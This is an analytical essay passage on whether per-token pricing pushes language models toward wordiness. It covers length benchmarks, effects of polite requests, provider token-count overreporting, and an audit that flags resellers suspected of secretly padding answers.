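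Newer models tended to be wordier, but the trend was weak. Among the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and excess length was 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation in excess length. Chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about 12% of the time.

Wordiness also depends a lot on the task. Grok 4 Fast added almost no text to a line of code but about 150 characters to a simple fact, while GPT-5.2 wrote the most when the message was vague. This pattern looks more like habits from training than a general attempt to raise bills, since a seller who wanted higher bills would have no reason to pad only some kinds of answer.

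The excess costs little on prompts this short. GPT-5.2's 87 extra characters are about 22 tokens, which would cost 33 cents per thousand answers at the earlier price of $15 per million output tokens. YapBench doesn't cover essays or personal advice, where answers have more room for padding and people agree less about how much is enough.

The length of a visible answer doesn't include hidden reasoning tokens, although customers pay for them. A model's visible answers can therefore get shorter while costing more. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), a study of how models react when someone disputes their answers, reports shorter visible answers from a newer model on one set of multiple-choice questions. The median first answer was 1,432 characters for GPT-4.1. For the newer GPT-5, it was 385 characters at the lowest reasoning setting and 184 at the highest. GPT-5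 may have moved its explanation from the visible answer into the hidden reasoning, though its two smaller versions wrote more at the highest setting than at the lowest.

### Short replies and short conversations

A more recent paper, *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026), tested 20 models on six kinds of task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna played most of the users and judged most of the results. In travel planning, five OpenAI models gave the shortest first replies, with medians of 43 to 57 words. The medians for 13 models from other developers ranged from 69 to 178 words.

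OpenAI's models gave brief replies but also had some of the shortest conversations, so their brevity does not seem to have been a way of getting more turns. They averaged 3.5 to 3.8 replies per conversation, compared with 3.8 to 5.0 for the other developers' models. The number of replies also varied widely with the type of user. Across models, a simulated traveller with no assigned personality received 3.5 replies on average, and a careful planner who wanted to go step by step received 4.7.

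Some of the short conversations ended with work unfinished. When travellers asked for help with two bookings, such as a flight and a hotel, GPT-6 Astra recorded a choice for only 46% of the items they needed, compared with 93% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. However, some travellers had asked to keep their options open, and Astra scored highest in the main comparison for meeting travellers' stated needs.

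A model can also shorten a conversation by asking too few questions. GPT-5.5 recorded a choice in 19 of its 67 first replies, before the traveller had stated any preferences, and 11 of those choices were wrong. A clarifying question would have been worth the extra turn.

*Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) compared three assistants with different personalities in a study of real people. The assistant with the shortest replies averaged 90 words per reply and 4.85 turns per conversation, while the one with the longest averaged 146 words and 4.19 turns. Multiplying these averages gives about 440 words per conversation for the brief assistant and 610 for the wordy one, so a seller charging by the token would still have earned more from the wordy one. The assistants also differed in manner, so reply length may not explain the difference in turns.

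Newer models have tended to need fewer turns for data analysis. In *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built ConDABench, a set of 1,420 problems drawn from published articles and notebooks. GPT-4o played the user and could consult the code behind the known answer. In one example, the user asks how the ratings of low-budget horror films relate to their budgets, without defining "low-budget". If the model asks what that means, the user replies that the limit is $1 million.

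On ConDABench, most new generations of models solved more problems in fewer turns, although the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was an exception. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did well in few turns, while GPT-4.1 achieved similar accuracy in much longer conversations. This trend is the opposite of what a seller who wanted more turns would choose. But ConDABench can't detect the effect of closing offers, because the conversation stops when the model gives its final answer. The turns it counts come largely from clarifying questions, and Dutta and colleagues worry that newer models may be no better at working with a user through a long task. Reasoning models may also use many hidden tokens in each turn, so a conversation with fewer turns isn't necessarily cheaper.

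### Does length follow the money?

If token revenue made models wordy, the companies that depend on it most should have the wordiest models. Some of the evidence fits. Anthropic earns most of its money from usage, while OpenAI answers hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing or a flat fee. OpenAI therefore has more reason to keep answers short, and its models gave the shortest replies in the travel test.

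Other developers fit the theory less well. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen were among those with longer first replies than OpenAI's, though their developers should have a weaker incentive to pad. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, had the longest travel conversations, at 5.0 replies. But Kimi K2, another open model, was the second least wordy in YapBench.

OpenAI's models also vary too much in wordiness for its pricing to be the main explanation. It sells both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.2 to developers by the token, but GPT-5.2's excess length was almost four times GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Seven of the ten least wordy entries in YapBench were OpenAI's, and the researchers tested them through a service for developers, where longer answers would have earned more.

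ChatGPT's flat fee could still be keeping the answers that OpenAI sells by the token short, if brevity learned for ChatGPT carries over to the versions that developers buy. But OpenAI may instead have found that people prefer brief answers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how OpenAI weighs computing costs when it trains and selects models. They would also need to count hidden tokens as well as visible ones.

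### A small habit at a large scale

A model's habit can add to the seller's revenue even if it has nothing to do with the seller's motives. In *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025) studied whether polite requests get shorter answers. They took real messages to ChatGPT and had GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each one in the opposite tone. For example, "Write a critique of the Hundred cricket format" became "Could you please write a critique of the Hundred cricket format?" They kept 15,961 pairs whose two versions differed by no more than five tokens, and sent both versions to the same model.

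The answers averaged 483 tokens for polite requests and 496 for the others. After adjusting for the length of the request, the difference was 14 tokens, or about 3%. When 401 people rated the answers to a sample of 20 pairs of requests, their quality ratings did not differ significantly between the two tones. The extra text seems to have been mostly rephrasing.

Alavi and colleagues estimate that the effect could be worth up to $11 million a month to OpenAI. They multiply 14 tokens by a price of $12 per million and by 2.2 billion requests a day, a figure for which they give no source. They also compare all requests being impolite with all being polite, though about a fifth of the requests in their sample were already polite. The unadjusted difference of 12 tokens is closer to what customers would see on their bills, since polite requests tend to be longer. Using that difference and excluding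 the requests that were already polite lowers the estimate to about $7.8 million.

Even that figure assumes that every request goes to a model with GPT-4 Turbo's prices and its tendency to write longer answers to impolite requests. It also measures revenue rather than profit, because OpenAI pays for the computing needed to generate the extra tokens. Most importantly, it doesn't imply that OpenAI made the model wordier for impolite customers or knew about the difference. The experiment varied the tone of the request and kept the pricing the same. If training had instead made answers to impolite requests shorter, the same calculation would show OpenAI losing revenue.

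Customers can apparently set a rough limit on the length of an answer by asking for one, although the researchers argue that customers have little control over length. When the researchers asked the model to describe earthing, the practice of walking barefoot on the ground, in 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 tokens, it used 118, 152, 211, 237 and 306. All except the shortest answer were within about 6% of the target. Developers can also set a hard cap, though it may cut an answer off in the middle.

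They also suggest charging customers for only the lowest possible number of tokens for each request. This would remove the reward for padding, but someone would have to determine that number. YapBench could set a shortest sufficient answer for "Who wrote 1984?", but had to drop or rewrite prompts when disagreement about that answer persisted.

### Charging for tokens the model never produced

A dishonest provider could report more tokens than the model used, whereas length bias and politeness effects don't require anyone to cheat. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows why per-token pricing rewards overreporting. The same text can usually be split into few tokens or many. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider reports four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer sees the same word either way and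 can't check the count.

For a single answer, the provider's gain is:

gain = price of the reported tokens − cost of generating the answer − cost of finding a false count

At $15 per million tokens, a provider charges $0.00003 for "Damascus" if it counts the word as two tokens and $0.00006 if it counts it as four. The word is equally useful to the customer and costs the same to compute, so almost all of the difference is profit.

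A rule that providers must disclose the probabilities behind each token would make cheating harder, because an unlikely split of the text into tokens would look suspicious. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split under such a rule is computationally hard in general. But they also show that a provider can find splits somewhat longer than the original cheaply enough to make a profit.

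Charging by the character removes the incentive to misreport how text was split into tokens. If a token's price differs from the total price of the pieces it could be split into, the provider gains by reporting whichever costs more. The only way to prevent this is to set each token's price equal to the total price of its characters. With an average of four characters per token, a price of $15 per million tokens becomes $3.75 per million characters. "Damascus" has eight characters, so it costs $0.00003 however the provider splits it.

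The provider can keep the same average margin after the switch, but its margin on individual tokens will vary, because a long token brings in more revenue than a short one and takes about the same computation to generate.

Charging by the character doesn't reduce the reward for verbosity, because the proof compares different ways of reporting the same text. "The oldest city in the world is Damascus." has 41 characters, so it would cost about five times as much as "Damascus" alone. The provider might even earn its best margin on padding made of long, common words, which are billed by the character but often generated as single tokens.

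### Hidden lengthening

A provider can also make the model write more without telling the customer. Because the model really produces the extra tokens, neither accurate counting nor charging by the character would prevent this. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (September 2026) examines this kind of inflation and proposes a test for it.

The researchers tested five ways of secretly changing the request, the instructions around it, or the model itself, using four open models they ran on their own machines. On 500 multiple-choice science questions, each manipulation made each model's average answer more than ten times longer. Accuracy fell by 1.88 percentage points on average.

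The multiplier is so large partly because the original answers were tiny, averaging between 4 and 28 tokens. A roughly tenfold increase takes a 28-token answer to about 290 tokens, an ordinary length for a chatbot. An answer that was already 600 tokens long would have much less room to grow. Changes in accuracy also varied widely around the average. In the worst case, a model's score fell from 83% to 67.6%, while some combinations scored slightly higher than the original. GPT-5.6 rated 97% of the answers as natural for two of the manipulations, but only 25% for the one that added the most text.

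A customer can't detect padding from length alone, since some questions need long answers. The researchers send each question twice, the second time with a request to show the reasoning. A normal service should write much more the second time. If something has already lengthened the first answer, the request has less effect. For example, an answer might grow from 20 tokens to 200 at a normal service, but only from 300 to 330 at one that pads.

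The audit uses 20 questions. Each scores two points if the answer doesn't grow, and one if it grows by 60% or less. The audit adds up the three highest scores and flags the service if the total is at least 3. On the open models without a system prompt, it almost never flagged a normal service. When the researchers used a system prompt to tell the models to be a helpful assistant, the false alarm rate averaged 1.8% but reached 7.3% for one model.

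They then audited 15 real services and flagged seven. These were third-party providers that sell access to OpenAI's models, and the paper doesn't name them.

| Model the service advertised | Services tested | Services flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2 | 1 |
| codex-auto-review | 1 | 0 |

A flag shows that a service responded weakly to a request for more detail, but not why. The table suggests that the model may be part of the reason. None of the four services selling GPT-4o mini raised a flag, compared with seven of the other eleven. If flags were unrelated to the model, a split this favourable to GPT-4o mini would occur about 5% of the time. The researchers had set the test's thresholds using small open models, and newer OpenAI models may explain their answers by default or do more hidden reasoning. Six of the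 seven flagged services scored exactly 3, the lowest score that raises a flag.

A provider could also have added its own instructions to improve the answers. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* counts any undisclosed change that lengthens answers as inflation, even one the provider says it made for quality, so a service can meet the definition without trying to raise anyone's bill. A service may also have sold a different model from the one it advertised. The paper cites an earlier audit that found resellers silently substituting models, with bills off by as much as 62.8%. The paper acknowledges that its flags don't prove deliberate manipulation.

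If some of these providers did pad answers to earn more, that would be a much more direct effect of per-token pricing than anything in the models' training. A reseller that charged a flat fee would lose money by padding. Sending the same 20 questions directly to OpenAI would help narrow down the explanations. If GPT-5.4 mini raised a flag there too, the resellers' flags could come from the model's ordinary behaviour. If it didn't, the next step would be to ask the resellers what they had changed.
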